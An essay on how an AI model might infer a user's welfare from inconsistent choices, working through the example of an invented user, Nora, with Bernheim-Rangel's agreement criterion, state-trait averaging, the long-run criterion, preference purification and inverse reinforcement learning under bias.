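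The repeated multiplication makes the test very demanding over long delays. Suppose each step is a day, β is 0.95 and δ is again 1. Waiting thirty days for a reward ranks above taking one today only if the later reward is about 4.7 times as large, and for a year's wait it must be about 135 million times as large. This is because a menu can include a small temptation on each day in between. If today's self expects tomorrow's self to give in to one, the distant reward is worth little to her, so she may as well take what she can have now. Bernheim and Rangel accept that for a person like this the criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

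### The cost of silence

Nora's assistant has to fill the hour, and the agreement criterion eliminates the feed but leaves three activities. To choose among them, the assistant must use a default, toss a coin or ask Nora. If it asks her, the time of day will determine her answer. An assistant that always planned her day at breakfast would in practice let the morning self decide.

Each additional self the assistant learns about can remove rankings but never add them. If Nora prefers scrolling to studying when she is on a crowded train, the assistant can no longer rank studying above scrolling, which leaves it with two of its three rankings.

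Random slips cause a similar problem if the assistant infers P* directly from her choices. Her morning self rates the series at 1 and the feed at 0. Under Boltzmann rationality with k equal to 1, she would pick the feed on about 27 per cent of the mornings when these were her only options. The chance that she would never pick it in ten such mornings is about 4 per cent, and a single slip leaves the pair unranked. Bernheim and Rangel do not require an observer to use raw behaviour, so the assistant could filter out the noise first. But the ranking would then depend on a model of her errors as well as on her choices.

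Bernheim accepts gaps. If a person would pay anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how someone presents it, he concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. That range is often enough to settle a practical question, such as whether to supply the object at a cost of $2. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that the criterion approaches the standard economic one as the inconsistencies in a person's choices shrink, so small disagreements leave small gaps, but Nora's disagreements are large.

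His deeper reason for accepting silence is that he doubts people carry a complete ranking in their heads. In his view, a person weighs the different aspects of her experience only when she has to choose or answer a question, and the weights can vary with the setting. If he is right, there may be no hidden ranking of studying and the series for the assistant to discover. Someone who believes that Nora has a true preference that tiredness distorts will see the silence as a failure to find it.

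Even if people have true preferences, their choices may not reveal them. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) imagines a man who always splits a prize equally with his partner because he would feel guilty otherwise. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize, but we couldn't learn this by offering to let someone else decide, because he would feel guilty about accepting. This is a good reason not to guess at hidden preferences, but it is also a weakness of relying on choice. Nora may study out of guilt and be happier if the assistant planned an evening of television for her.

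### Setting aside mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude some choices so that fewer options go unranked. Excluding choices never removes a ranking under P* and may add some, because fewer choices can conflict. They find exclusion most convincing when the person was mistaken about the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, step into the road and get hit by traffic from the right, but their stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit.

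Bernheim later defined mistakes without assuming any knowledge of true preferences. For a choice to count as a mistake, the person must misunderstand her options or their consequences in a way that conflicts with information available to her, which he calls characterization failure. She must also prefer another available option in settings where she understands the options and their consequences properly.

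He illustrates this with a study he did with Ambuehl and Lusardi, in which people valued pairs of equivalent assets, one described simply and the other less so. For example, $10 growing at 6 per cent a day for 15 days is worth the same as a promise of about $24 in 15 days. If someone values these differently and also fails a test on compound interest, it is reasonable to ignore their valuation of the growing $10 and keep their valuation of the promised $24. The researchers found that financial education improved people's understanding but, by this standard, did not make them better off overall.

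Ignoring Nora's evening self would add two rankings, because her other selves both rate studying and friends above the series. It would leave only the order of studying and friends undecided. The assistant could justify ignoring that self if she believed every evening that an episode lasted twenty minutes when it lasted an hour. Tiredness alone is not a misunderstanding, and an assistant that ignored her evening choices because she was tired would be favoring her other selves.

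In the 10-or-15 case, the person knows both rewards and both dates, so there is no misunderstanding to correct. If an analyst discards the choice made at time 1, the remaining choice favors waiting for the 15, and if he discards the one made at time 0, it favors taking the 10. Bernheim and Rangel describe an argument for each. Choosing in advance may protect people from lapses of self-control, or people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. Asking the person which self to trust does not help, because if she answers before time 1, she is giving another judgement from a distance. Economists who use the long-run criterion, which ignores β, side with the choice made at time 0.

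Bernheim and Rangel also consider keeping only choices that fix a whole plan at once, on the grounds that a plan made in stages does not express a single point of view. When a person spreads a budget over her life, the best plans are then exactly those her first self prefers. But the first self prevails partly because no choice can show what later selves would have wanted for past consumption, which is a poor reason to give her authority over them.

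An analyst can also introduce a contested judgement by treating a choice as an error. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price labels included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till. They treated the purchases made without the tax on the label as mistaken. Bernheim objects that they asserted the mistake without proving it, since their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. The new labels may have made people think about handing money to the government, changing what they cared about at that moment. Requiring demonstrable error keeps contested judgements out only when there is a factual belief to check and the analyst checks it.

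### Mistakes that every self shares

If a person makes the same mistake on every occasion, her choices will not conflict, so the agreement criterion will preserve the mistake. *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare* (Dalton and Ghosal, 2011) gives the example of a man deciding whether to drink alcohol.

| | If he is drunk | If he is sober |
|---|---|---|
| He drinks | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |
| He does not drink | −2 | 0 |

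The man treats his state as fixed. Drinking then looks better to him by 1 whether he is drunk or sober, so he always drinks. But drinking makes him drunk, so he actually gets −1 if he drinks and 0 if he doesn't. Since he never abstains, P* ranks drinking above abstaining. Dalton and Ghosal conclude that choices alone are not an adequate measure of welfare.

Pettigrew's example of Maura and Noni is similar. Both want to see *Washington*, but only because one of them is wrong about what kind of film it is. Under the agreement criterion they should go, whereas under the average of their ratings they should stay at home. So the claim that the criterion keeps only what every set of weights would support is true only when the selves have the same beliefs.

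Dalton and Ghosal suggest a way to detect some of these mistakes. In their example, a smoker chooses between a restaurant where everyone must smoke and one where nobody may, and also chooses whether to smoke in a restaurant that allows both. If he chooses the smoke-free restaurant but smokes when he can, their model implies that one of the two choices is against his interests, though it does not show which. Bernheim and Rangel would count the choice of restaurant as a choice about smoking under another ancillary condition. Because the two choices conflict, P* would rank neither option above the other unless the analyst could show that one of the choices rested on an error.

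Bernheim's definition of a mistake could also cover the drinker, if there were evidence that he misjudged how alcohol would affect him and would abstain if he understood it. Applying the definition requires some setting in which he judges those effects correctly. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant, who separately proposed a relation much like P*, have a model of choice from lists in which the order of the options can always distort what people pick. Bernheim replies that the distortion seems inescapable only because the model is limited to lists. Placing two options side by side on a screen might not produce it.

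Bernheim is sceptical of claims that someone is making a mistake when no setting could correct it. An economist might claim that Norman, who never orders salad, really prefers it and avoids it out of habit. If nothing would ever lead Norman to order salad, Bernheim sees no reason to believe the claim. His argument is persuasive about salad, but less reassuring about errors that a suitable setting would reveal if anyone tried it. An assistant that sees Nora only through one app has few such settings available.

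### Learning from people whose choices do not move

When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck apply a related idea to framing in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020). They begin with people who choose the same option however the options are presented, and take those choices to reveal their preferences.

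Suppose an employer randomly assigns workers either to sign up for a pension plan themselves or to be enrolled automatically, and 40 per cent of the first group join while 80 per cent of the second stay in. If a default never pushes anyone towards the opposite choice, 40 per cent of workers would join under either arrangement, 20 per cent would stay out under either, and the other 40 per cent would follow the default. Of the 60 per cent whose choice does not depend on the default, two thirds prefer to join.

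Extending that figure to everyone requires assuming that people who follow the default have the same mix of preferences as people who don't. A weaker version assumes this only among people who are alike in observable ways, such as age and income. Either assumption could be false. Workers who follow the default may do so because they have little to gain from the plan, in which case two thirds is too high for them. Without the assumption, the data show only that between 40 and 80 per cent of all workers prefer to join.

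The method also has the problem of shared mistakes, because someone who misunderstands pensions may consistently choose badly. It estimates proportions in a population rather than one person's preferences. If two thirds of the people whose evenings resemble Nora's, but whose choices never change, prefer seeing friends to watching the series, the assistant has some evidence about which she would prefer. But that evidence comes from people who differ from her in the respect that made her choices hard to interpret.

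## Separating lasting preferences from passing ones

The agreement criterion discards a ranking if even one self disagrees, so it leaves Nora's assistant unable to choose among three activities. A less demanding way to keep the stable component of her preferences is to estimate how much of each preference lasts and rely on that part, even when some selves disagree.

The case for separating lasting preferences from passing ones is strongest when a decision outlasts the state in which someone made it. Norman, who orders lunch a week ahead and picks a sandwich because he is hungry, resembles some of the workers in a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes the experiment, in which workers chose free snacks that would arrive a week later. Some chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon,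 and the delivery time varied in the same way. For any given delivery time, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. That hunger would be gone by the evening, days before the snack arrived.

An assistant trying to pick a snack that the worker will enjoy next week has good reason to discount the effect of this afternoon's hunger on the worker's choice. The reason is stronger for a lease, a degree course or a pension. A person lives with these through hundreds of moods, so what she prefers across those moods is a better guide than what a single mood adds.

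### Trait, occasion and error

Psychologists meet this problem when they measure anxiety or irritability with a questionnaire, because the answers depend partly on the day. Latent state-trait theory, developed by Rolf Steyer and colleagues, splits each answer into three parts:

observed value = lasting trait + occasion + error

*A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines the trait as the person's own average across situations. The occasion term is how far her true state departs from that average at the time, and the error is the difference between her questionnaire score and her true state. Both have an average of zero. Researchers often also assume that neither carries over from one occasion to the next, as in *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models*.

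Under these assumptions, the ups and downs tend to cancel in an average of several readings. How well an average of n readings reveals the trait is given by

reliability = trait variance / (trait variance + occasion and error variance / n)

Part of the variance in a set of readings is trait variance, the spread between people's lasting levels. The rest is the spread of each person's readings around her own level. In *Longitudinal relation between state-trait maternal irritability and harsh parenting*, the trait accounted for about 32 to 45 per cent of the variance in mothers' answers to questions about irritability. If the trait's share is 40 per cent, one reading has a reliability of 0.4, an average of four has a reliability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/4) = 0.73, and an average of ten reaches 0.87.

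The formula counts a bad mood as measurement error, like a slip of the pen, though psychologists usually don't. *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* includes the effect of the occasion in the true score, and uses one coefficient for the trait's share of reliability and another for the occasion's. A mother's irritability on Monday is real, but whether it should count depends on what the measurement is for.

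Nora's assistant has to work out which activities she likes better, so the variation that matters is between activities. Her twelve ratings give an estimated variance of about 4.4 for lasting differences between activities and 7.8 for everything else. One self's ratings have a reliability of 4.4 / (4.4 + 7.8) = 0.36, and the average of all three has a reliability of 4.4 / (4.4 + 7.8/3) = 0.63. These figures are rough because they come from only four activities and three selves, but they suggest how much an assistant risks by planning from a single conversation.

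The best simple estimate of Nora's trait is thus an average over occasions, which is 6.33 for friends, 5.33 for studying, 4.67 for the series and 0.33 for the feed. Aggregation with equal weights produces the same numbers. The two methods differ in how they treat departures from the average. On a weekday evening, someone who aggregates can treat Nora's 9 for the series as the claim of a self who is about to live through the hour, and may give that self more weight. On the trait view, the 9 consists of a lasting 4.67 and a passing 4.33, and the assistant plans by the 4.67 even while she wants the series.

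The trait view also has weights, but they are easy to miss because they come from how often the assistant samples each situation. If Nora mostly opens the app after work, the assistant may collect three evening ratings for every one morning rating and one weekend rating. The series then averages 6.4 and friends 5.8, so the series comes first, just as it does when the evening self has three fifths of the weight. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions does not help, because evenings shift Nora's ratings in the same direction each time and the effect does not average out.

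Neighbouring occasions can also resemble each other. *Analyzing Stability and Change in Dyadic Attachment* uses a version of the model in which one occasion affects the next, as is probably true for Nora. Thirty ratings from one miserable month therefore give much less information about her lasting tastes than the formula implies for n = 30.

### Deleting, staying silent or shrinking

A stricter version of the trait view keeps only the components of a person's preferences that vary little, whereas averaging keeps them all. Suppose the assistant treats each activity as a component of Nora's preferences and keeps it if its highest and lowest ratings differ by 3 points or less.

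| Activity | Ratings | Range | Average | With unsteady activities set to 0 | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9, 2, 5 | 7 | 5.33 | 0 | 4.9 |
| See friends | 6, 5, 8 | 3 | 6.33 | 6.33 | 5.5 |
| Watch a series | 1, 9, 4 | 8 | 4.67 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Scroll a feed | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.8 |

Only friends and the feed pass the stability test, and the feed passes because Nora's opinion of it is consistently low. If the assistant sets studying and the series to 0, it ranks scrolling above both, although every one of Nora's selves ranks it below both. A limit of 2 points would give a worse result, because friends would also drop out and the feed would rank first.

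Treating an unsteady value as zero is a mistake. Nora's ratings for studying swing so much that any single number describes her attitude badly, and 0 is a worse description than most. Whether a value passes the 3-point limit also depends on the scale. Her choices between gambles in the evening would fit her evening ratings equally well if the assistant tripled them. But her ratings for friends would then be 6, 15 and 8, and only the feed would be steady enough to keep. So an assistant that looks for stable components still has to put the selves on one scale.

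The assistant could avoid the absurd result by not ranking the activities it has dropped. It would then rank friends above the feed and leave out studying and the series. But this loses information, because all her selves agree that studying and the series are both better than the feed. If the assistant restores those two rankings because all her selves accept them, it has the same three rankings that the agreement criterion gave it, and measuring stability has added nothing.

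The other repair is to shrink the estimates, moving each one part of the way towards the overall average, instead of deleting them. Statisticians do this with noisy measurements of several similar things, and they move the measurements further when the data are less reliable. Nora's twelve ratings average 4.17. With a reliability of 0.63, the assistant keeps 63 per cent of the distance between each activity's estimate and 4.17. The estimate for friends falls from 6.33 to 5.5, the one for the feed rises from 0.33 to 1.8, and the four activities stay in the same order.

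If every activity's score shrinks by the same fraction, the assistant should make the same choice with less confidence. Seeing friends now leads studying by about 0.6 points instead of 1, so the assistant might ask Nora before it books anything.

The order can change if the assistant shrinks the scores of unsteady activities toward the overall average more than those of steady ones. As under the original rule, the assistant can then choose an activity that every self likes less. Suppose the overall average is 4, and Nora's selves rate dancing at 6, 6 and 9 but all rate cooking at 5. Dancing averages 7, which is 3 above the overall average. Because its ratings vary, the assistant keeps only a quarter of that lead, so dancing scores 4.75. Cooking keeps its full lead and scores 5, so the assistant plans an evening of cooking even though every self prefers dancing. A designer who wants to penalise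 unsteadiness therefore needs the agreement criterion as a check.

Of the two repairs, shrinking suits small decisions that the assistant has to make anyway, such as how to fill an hour. Silence makes more sense when the assistant can wait or ask, and when a wrong guess would be hard to undo.

### The long-run criterion

Economists have studied present bias more closely than any other passing influence. The long-run criterion removes this bias by setting β to 1, which leaves exponential discounting. In the choice between 10 at time 1 and 15 at time 2, with δ equal to 1, the criterion ranks the 15 higher at every date.

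The argument for setting aside present bias and keeping a person's lasting preferences is that her selves at different times disagree about very little. Present bias affects a comparison only when one of the options is immediate, so each self gives extra weight only to her own moment.

However, present bias may itself be one of a person's most stable traits. Someone whose β is 0.5 this year may well have the same β in ten years, even though the moment it favours will have changed. A test of stability would therefore not be enough to remove β. The long-run criterion also needs the judgement that an outcome does not matter more just because it is sooner. Many people would accept that judgement, but it is a claim about what is good for someone, which measurement cannot establish.

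Economists often justify the criterion on the grounds that it matches the preferences of the first self, who made the plan before facing temptation. That is accurate only if the first self has no immediate reward available. Kang (2015), in *Welfare criteria for quasi-hyperbolic time preferences*, describes the long-run criterion as utility in a "fictitious period 0". Every outcome is still in the future at that point, so β multiplies them all equally and can't change their ranking. If the 10 were available at time 0 and the 15 at time 1, a real first self with a β of 0.5 would take the 10, whereas the long-run criterion would still favour waiting.

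Using the first self's preferences as the standard has drawn sharp criticism. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer find it odd that a planner should forever guard the interests of selves who no longer exist. In *Commitment and Welfare*, Caliendo and Findley (2014) try to answer such critics by asking whether later selves would accept the first self's plan.

In one of their models, a person plants a tree at time 0, when there is nothing to eat. From time 1 until the last period, the tree bears one fruit per period. She can eat each fruit at once or leave it for one period to ripen, after which it rots. Suppose a ripe fruit is worth 10 and an unripe one 5, and that each self multiplies all future enjoyment by 0.4. The first self wants every fruit to ripen. But every later self prefers an unripe fruit now, worth 5, to a ripe one next period, worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. She also knows that her later selves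 will feel the same, so she eats every fruit unripe unless someone makes her wait.

With two periods after planting, there is one fruit, and the self at time 1 would rather eat it than obey the plan. With three periods, there are two fruits. Obeying the plan is now worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 to that self, and the free-for-all is worth 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 7, so she prefers the plan. The selves after her prefer it too. She gives up one treat but gains from the restraint the plan imposes on the other selves, and that gain grows as more selves follow.

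Caliendo and Findley prove that once the number of periods passes a threshold, every self prefers the first self's plan to letting each self choose for itself. The threshold is 3 in this example, but it rises to 11 if each self multiplies the value of the future by 0.1. They find the same pattern when a person has a week to eat a cake. With β at 0.8, δ at 0.95 and no concern for past enjoyment, the self on the first day would give up just under 1 per cent of the cake to have everyone follow the plan. The self on the seventh day would give up about a third, because the others leave her 8 per cent of the cake without the plan and 12 per cent with it.

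This supports commitment, at least for people who foresee their own temptations and care somewhat about their other selves. It is much weaker support for letting the first self decide, because Caliendo and Findley compare her plan only with the free-for-all, and other plans can pass the same test. For example, the self at time 1 would most like to eat the first fruit at once and have the other selves wait. With four periods after planting and selves who ignore the past, the three possibilities are worth the following.

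| Judged by | Free-for-all | First self's plan | Plan that the self at time 1 likes best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self at time 0 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Self at time 1 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Self at time 2 | 7 | 18 | 8 |
| Self at time 3 | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| Self at time 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Every self prefers both plans to the free-for-all, so some commitment would help. But the selves disagree about which plan is better, which leaves open whose commitment it should be. Caliendo and Findley suggest comparing the ideal plans of all the selves as a next step.

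### Writing the context into the preference

The trait view requires that some preferences are temporary. The economists Stigler and Becker would deny this. In a 1977 article, they proposed explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and skills rather than changes in taste. A man who listens to more music every year, for example, need not have come to care more about it. On their account, practice has made him better at appreciating music, so each hour of listening now gives him more of what he always wanted.

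Nora's preferences may be stable when we describe them this way. Perhaps she always wants to learn when she is fresh, to rest when she is tired and to see people when she has a whole day free. Her evening rating of 9 for the series would then reflect a lasting preference, one she may report every weekday evening for years.

The essay *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* gives simpler examples. Someone might like apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends, or want an orange only because she has eaten apples all week. She may also mispredict her own wants, expecting to want another apple tomorrow when she will be bored with them. The essay takes this as a reason to assess preferences over time instead of at one moment. It adds that a person may have a settled wish for variety, or a wish to follow her different tastes at different times.

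If the assistant acts on Nora's average ratings, it will send her to see friends in every free hour. Over one weekday morning, one weekday evening and one weekend hour, the self living through each hour would rate it 6, 5 and 8 respectively, for a total of 19. If the assistant instead lets her study in the morning, watch the series in the evening and see friends at the weekend, the total is 9 + 9 + 8 = 26. By treating her context as noise, the assistant loses more than a quarter of the value she could have had. An assistant that aggregates her selves could make the same mistake by choosing one activity for all occasions, but with less justification, because the sum already includes her evening preferences.

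*Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* draws a related distinction from psychology, between situations the researcher has recorded and ones she has not. If she did not record the situation, the model's occasion term includes all of its effects, even how this particular person reacts to it. If she did, a model can estimate how the person usually responds in that situation, and part of what looked like passing fluctuation turns out to be a lasting pattern.

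The objection is therefore correct about Nora's evenings, but an observer who can add any condition he likes can make every preference look stable. He could describe Nora's sudden wish for a cigarette as a permanent preference for cigarettes on wet Thursdays after an argument with her sister. That condition may never recur, and it explains nothing. A reasonable requirement is that the condition predict what she wants on occasions the assistant has not yet seen. "Tired after work" would probably meet this requirement, unlike the wet Thursday after an argument.

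A condition may predict her choices well and still not belong in her values. "Wants the series whenever it is one click away" could accurately describe present bias, or what a streaming service has taught her. So the assistant still has to judge which conditions change what an hour is worth to her and which only change what she chooses. Bernheim and Rangel faced the same judgement when they separated the features of an option from the ancillary conditions of a choice.

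### Whether there is anyone underneath

Many behavioural economists hope to correct for such distortions by working out what a person would choose if she reasoned without mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that it assumes an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they doubt that this agent exists.

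In one thought experiment, a man called Joe enters a cafeteria and takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Economists who want to purify Joe's preferences assume that SuperReasoner would choose the same food however it was displayed.

But it is not obvious that he would. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Those facts may not determine which is better overall, and no known rule of reasoning guarantees that they do. If they don't, he still feels Joe's inclination towards the food at the front, and he makes no error by following it. If a rational person must have a preference between the two, SuperReasoner could adopt one arbitrarily, but we would learn nothing about Joe from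 it.

An experiment with coffee mugs shows that people may have little lasting preference to recover. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a mug and asked what price they would sell it for, and asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or cash. The median value was $7.12 for those who already had the mug and $3.12 for those who did not. The difference seems irrational, but the experiment does not show whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

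Infante and colleagues accept that some choices can fairly be called mistakes, such as when a household picks a more expensive energy tariff for an identical product because the price lists are confusing. They dispute the assumption that choices about cake, mugs and Mars bars work the same way. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to Hausman, they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

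A later defence, *The econ within or the econ above*, tries to do without the inner agent. It distinguishes rational procedures of thought from structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On this account, purifying Nora's preferences means finding a coherent set of them. That makes the project less mysterious, but there are usually several ways to make preferences coherent. Nora could settle on always preferring the series to studying, or the reverse, and coherence alone gives no reason to choose one over the other.

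This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the trait-state model, because an average of someone's ratings exists whether or not she has an inner self. But this defense gives up the claim that the average is what she really wants. If one person valued a mug at $7.12 as an owner and at $3.12 otherwise, the midpoint of $5.12 would be a convenient summary, but she might not agree to it in either position.

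### Inferring utilities beneath biased choices

If some choices conceal a more lasting preference, an AI system needs a way to find it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) developed one in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. When a smoker who wants to quit smokes every day, a system that treats all mistakes as random noise infers that he values smoking. Their method also allows for the possibility that he is biased or misinformed.

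They tested it in a small simulated town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each place has an immediate utility and a delayed one, so a doughnut can be tempting now and disappointing later. The diner multiplies utility that is d steps away by 1 / (1 + k × d), where k measures his impatience. This hyperbolic discounting produces preference reversals much as β does. A naive diner sets out for the café along the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated diner foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

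The system considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise, computes how likely each would be to produce the observed route, and raises the probability of those that fit. If a diner heads for the café but ends up with a doughnut, a simple preference for doughnuts doesn't explain his route well, because he could have gone to a nearer doughnut shop. A better explanation is that he values the café somewhat more but gives in when the doughnuts are close. A long detour may mean that he was avoiding temptation, or that he was walking to the noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

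In one test, the diner chose doughnuts two times out of three. The system still gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café, because he took the detour the third time. A version that did not model impatience inferred that he preferred doughnuts and could account for the detour only as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements. A group of 120 participants who had already seen evidence that the diner liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of his behaviour. Other participants, who had not seen that evidence, more often mentioned false beliefs or a plain preference for one branch. Of 50 people who saw the three occasions, 54 per cent thought that he preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to an even split, so this result shows only that people find the inference plausible.

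The system could reach its answer only because its designers told it what kinds of people to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why it needed such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and includes her biases. Even if an observer knows her complete policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with her behaviour given a suitable planner.

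Three explanations fit anyone's behavior. The diner may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what he does at every step, including the detour. He may be perfectly anti-rational and always choose what he likes least. Or he may have no preferences and simply behave this way. Watching him for longer cannot rule out any of these, because each already predicts everything he will do.

Scientists normally dismiss such explanations because simpler ones are available, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity does not rule them out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of the diner also determines his policy, so its program needs only a short addition to produce the policy. Another short addition turns the policy into any of the three odd explanations, so they are almost as short as the shortest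 possible explanation. Similarly, reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program, so an observer cannot use simplicity to determine whether Nora loves studying or hates it.

The proof requires a language in which these additions are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation we would find sensible is longer than the odd ones. It has to include how strong each bias is and where it operates, and people disagree about these details across cultures and even with themselves.

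Inference still isn't hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being foolish, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. An AI system also needs such assumptions to infer what people want.

Evans and colleagues made at least two assumptions. They assumed that the diner tends to choose the option with more utility, which rules out the anti-rational explanation. They also treated his impatience as a distortion of his preferences rather than one of them. An observer who counted the impatience among his values could use the same formula, predict the same routes and conclude that he got what he wanted on two occasions. The conclusion that he prefers the café in the long run therefore depends partly on how the designers chose to separate bias from value.

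The online discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay about learning a complete utility function from human behaviour, considers another assumption, that people may be mistaken in anything they do but not in what they say about how they want their lives to go. This has some appeal because it would let the smoker overrule his own habit. One commenter points out that people could be wrong about this too. Another worries that an individual's values may have no stable core, and the essay's author agrees that the order in which someone hears moral arguments could change even their considered goals. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise cite evidence that the order of survey questions can affect how people assess their own values. If the assistant asks Nora how she wants her evenings to go, her answer at breakfast may differ from her answer after dinner.

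## Does lasting long give a preference authority?

Even if Nora's assistant could measure exactly how long each of her preferences lasts, it would still need a reason to follow the longer-lasting ones. An assistant that aggregated her selves would need no such reason, because it would count even a short-lived self simply for being one of hers.

Plans depend on lasting preferences, which is one reason to trust them. Kanwal and Tran cite identity research which finds that people commit long-term to acting as the sort of person they think they are, and that these commitments guide them in many situations. Lasting preferences also survive changes of mood, so they are a better guide than passing ones when choosing a lease or a degree course.

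Experience also tends to weed out mistakes. Suppose that half of a person's new enthusiasms are sound and half are mistaken, and that each year she drops 5 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the mistaken ones. After five years, about 77 per cent of the sound ones and 17 per cent of the mistaken ones remain, so about 82 per cent of the remaining enthusiasms are sound. In that case, lasting is good evidence that an enthusiasm is sound. But if she drops both kinds at the same rate, half of those that remain are mistaken however long she waits.

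Some preferences last for reasons unrelated to their merit. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people persist with failing projects because of what they have already invested, and that choosing something can make them value it more, mostly when their initial preference was weak. For example, a woman who has spent ten years restoring a boat may want to finish it mainly because she has already put so much time into it.

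### Four test cases

Victor, an invented smoker, has craved cigarettes every day for thirty years and has wanted to quit for almost as long. Both preferences are stable, so a test of stability gives no reason to favour one over the other. A defender of the test could rank considered judgements above cravings, but that ranking would depend on the kind of preference rather than how long it has lasted. If Victor had never wanted to quit, the test would favour smoking.

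Under aggregation, the answer depends on the weights. Suppose that Victor rates a life of smoking at 9 and a life without it at 3 when he is craving, and at 1 and 9 when he isn't. Smoking scores higher overall if his craving self has more than about 57 per cent of the weight, which is quite possible if each self is weighted by how long it lasts and he craves for most of the day. Aggregation also counts Victor at seventy, who may have damaged lungs and regret smoking, but it cannot discount the craving on the grounds that nicotine produced it.

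The second case is contentment adapted to deprivation, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace to the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Ruth's family never let her go to school, and she has been content without it at every age. Her contentment passes any test of stability, and it also meets the agreement criterion, because none of her selves has ever disagreed.

Aggregation can do better here, because Pettigrew's rule counts the self who would exist if Ruth went to school. Suppose she would always rate life without school at 6, while she rates life with it at 4 now and would rate it at 9 afterwards. School wins if her present self has less than 60 per cent of the weight. Unfortunately, the rule treats every change that raises a later self's rating the same way, including adaptation to captivity. Suppose a free woman would always rate her freedom at 8. She rates captivity at 2 now, but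 would adapt to it and rate it at 10 if she were captive. The rule favours captivity if her present self has less than a quarter of the weight.

Marek ate meat for twenty years and became convinced three weeks ago that it is wrong. If the assistant estimates his lasting preference by averaging monthly ratings, it has 240 ratings of 8 for meat, and even if every future rating is 0, the average won't fall to 4 for another twenty years. Giving recent ratings more weight would lower the average sooner, but whoever sets the weights is deciding how long someone must hold a moral conviction before it counts, even though every long-held principle was once as new as Marek's.

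In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that a person normally owes each of her selves some weight, but may give none to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. His example, a past self who valued eating meat, is similar to Marek's case, so Marek can disregard his earlier preference at once. This is sensible for Marek, but the permission is broad. A recruit to a violent sect may sincerely find his former tolerance abhorrent, and since the present self makes the judgement, he can give no weight to the only selves who would object.

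The last case is a brief but intense wish. On the night of a meteor shower, Nora badly wants to drive out to the hills. A week later, after a dreadful meeting, she wants just as badly to resign by email before bed. Neither wish will last until morning, so an assistant that trusts only stable preferences ignores both.

Aggregation separates the two wishes by how bad each is for her other selves. Suppose she has a hundred equally weighted selves. Tonight's self rates the drive at 10 and staying in at 0, tomorrow's tired self rates them at 4 and 5, and the rest don't mind. The drive wins by 9 points. Tonight's self also rates resigning at 10 and staying at 0, but the other 99 rate resigning at 4 and staying at 6, so resigning loses by 594 to 406. Aggregation handles this pair much better than stability does, because it lets a passing wish determine how she spends one evening without letting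 it determine her whole career.

### Judging how a preference arose

The problem seems to be the nicotine in Victor's case and the locked school door in Ruth's. A third view judges a preference by how it arose. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values can be changed in legitimate and illegitimate ways, so AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The duty not to prevent legitimate changes conflicts with a strict preference for stability, which would treat preventing any change as harmless or even as a success.

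Values can change in several ways. Marek's new value replaced an old one. A value can also develop alongside others, as when a runner who cares about winning begins to care about her teammates too. Or a person can refine a value she already has, for instance by deciding that loyalty doesn't require her to hide a friend's fraud. An observer looking for instability will notice replacement most easily. But the form of a change is a poor guide to its legitimacy, since a news feed could gradually refine a man's patriotism into contempt for foreigners.

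No one could avoid the problem by preventing all change either, because people meet situations they have never considered. If a company offers to imitate a woman's late father's voice, she may have no earlier preference about it, so whatever she comes to want will be new. Saying that she held the preference all along without knowing it explains nothing if she might have gone either way, depending on whom she talked to first.

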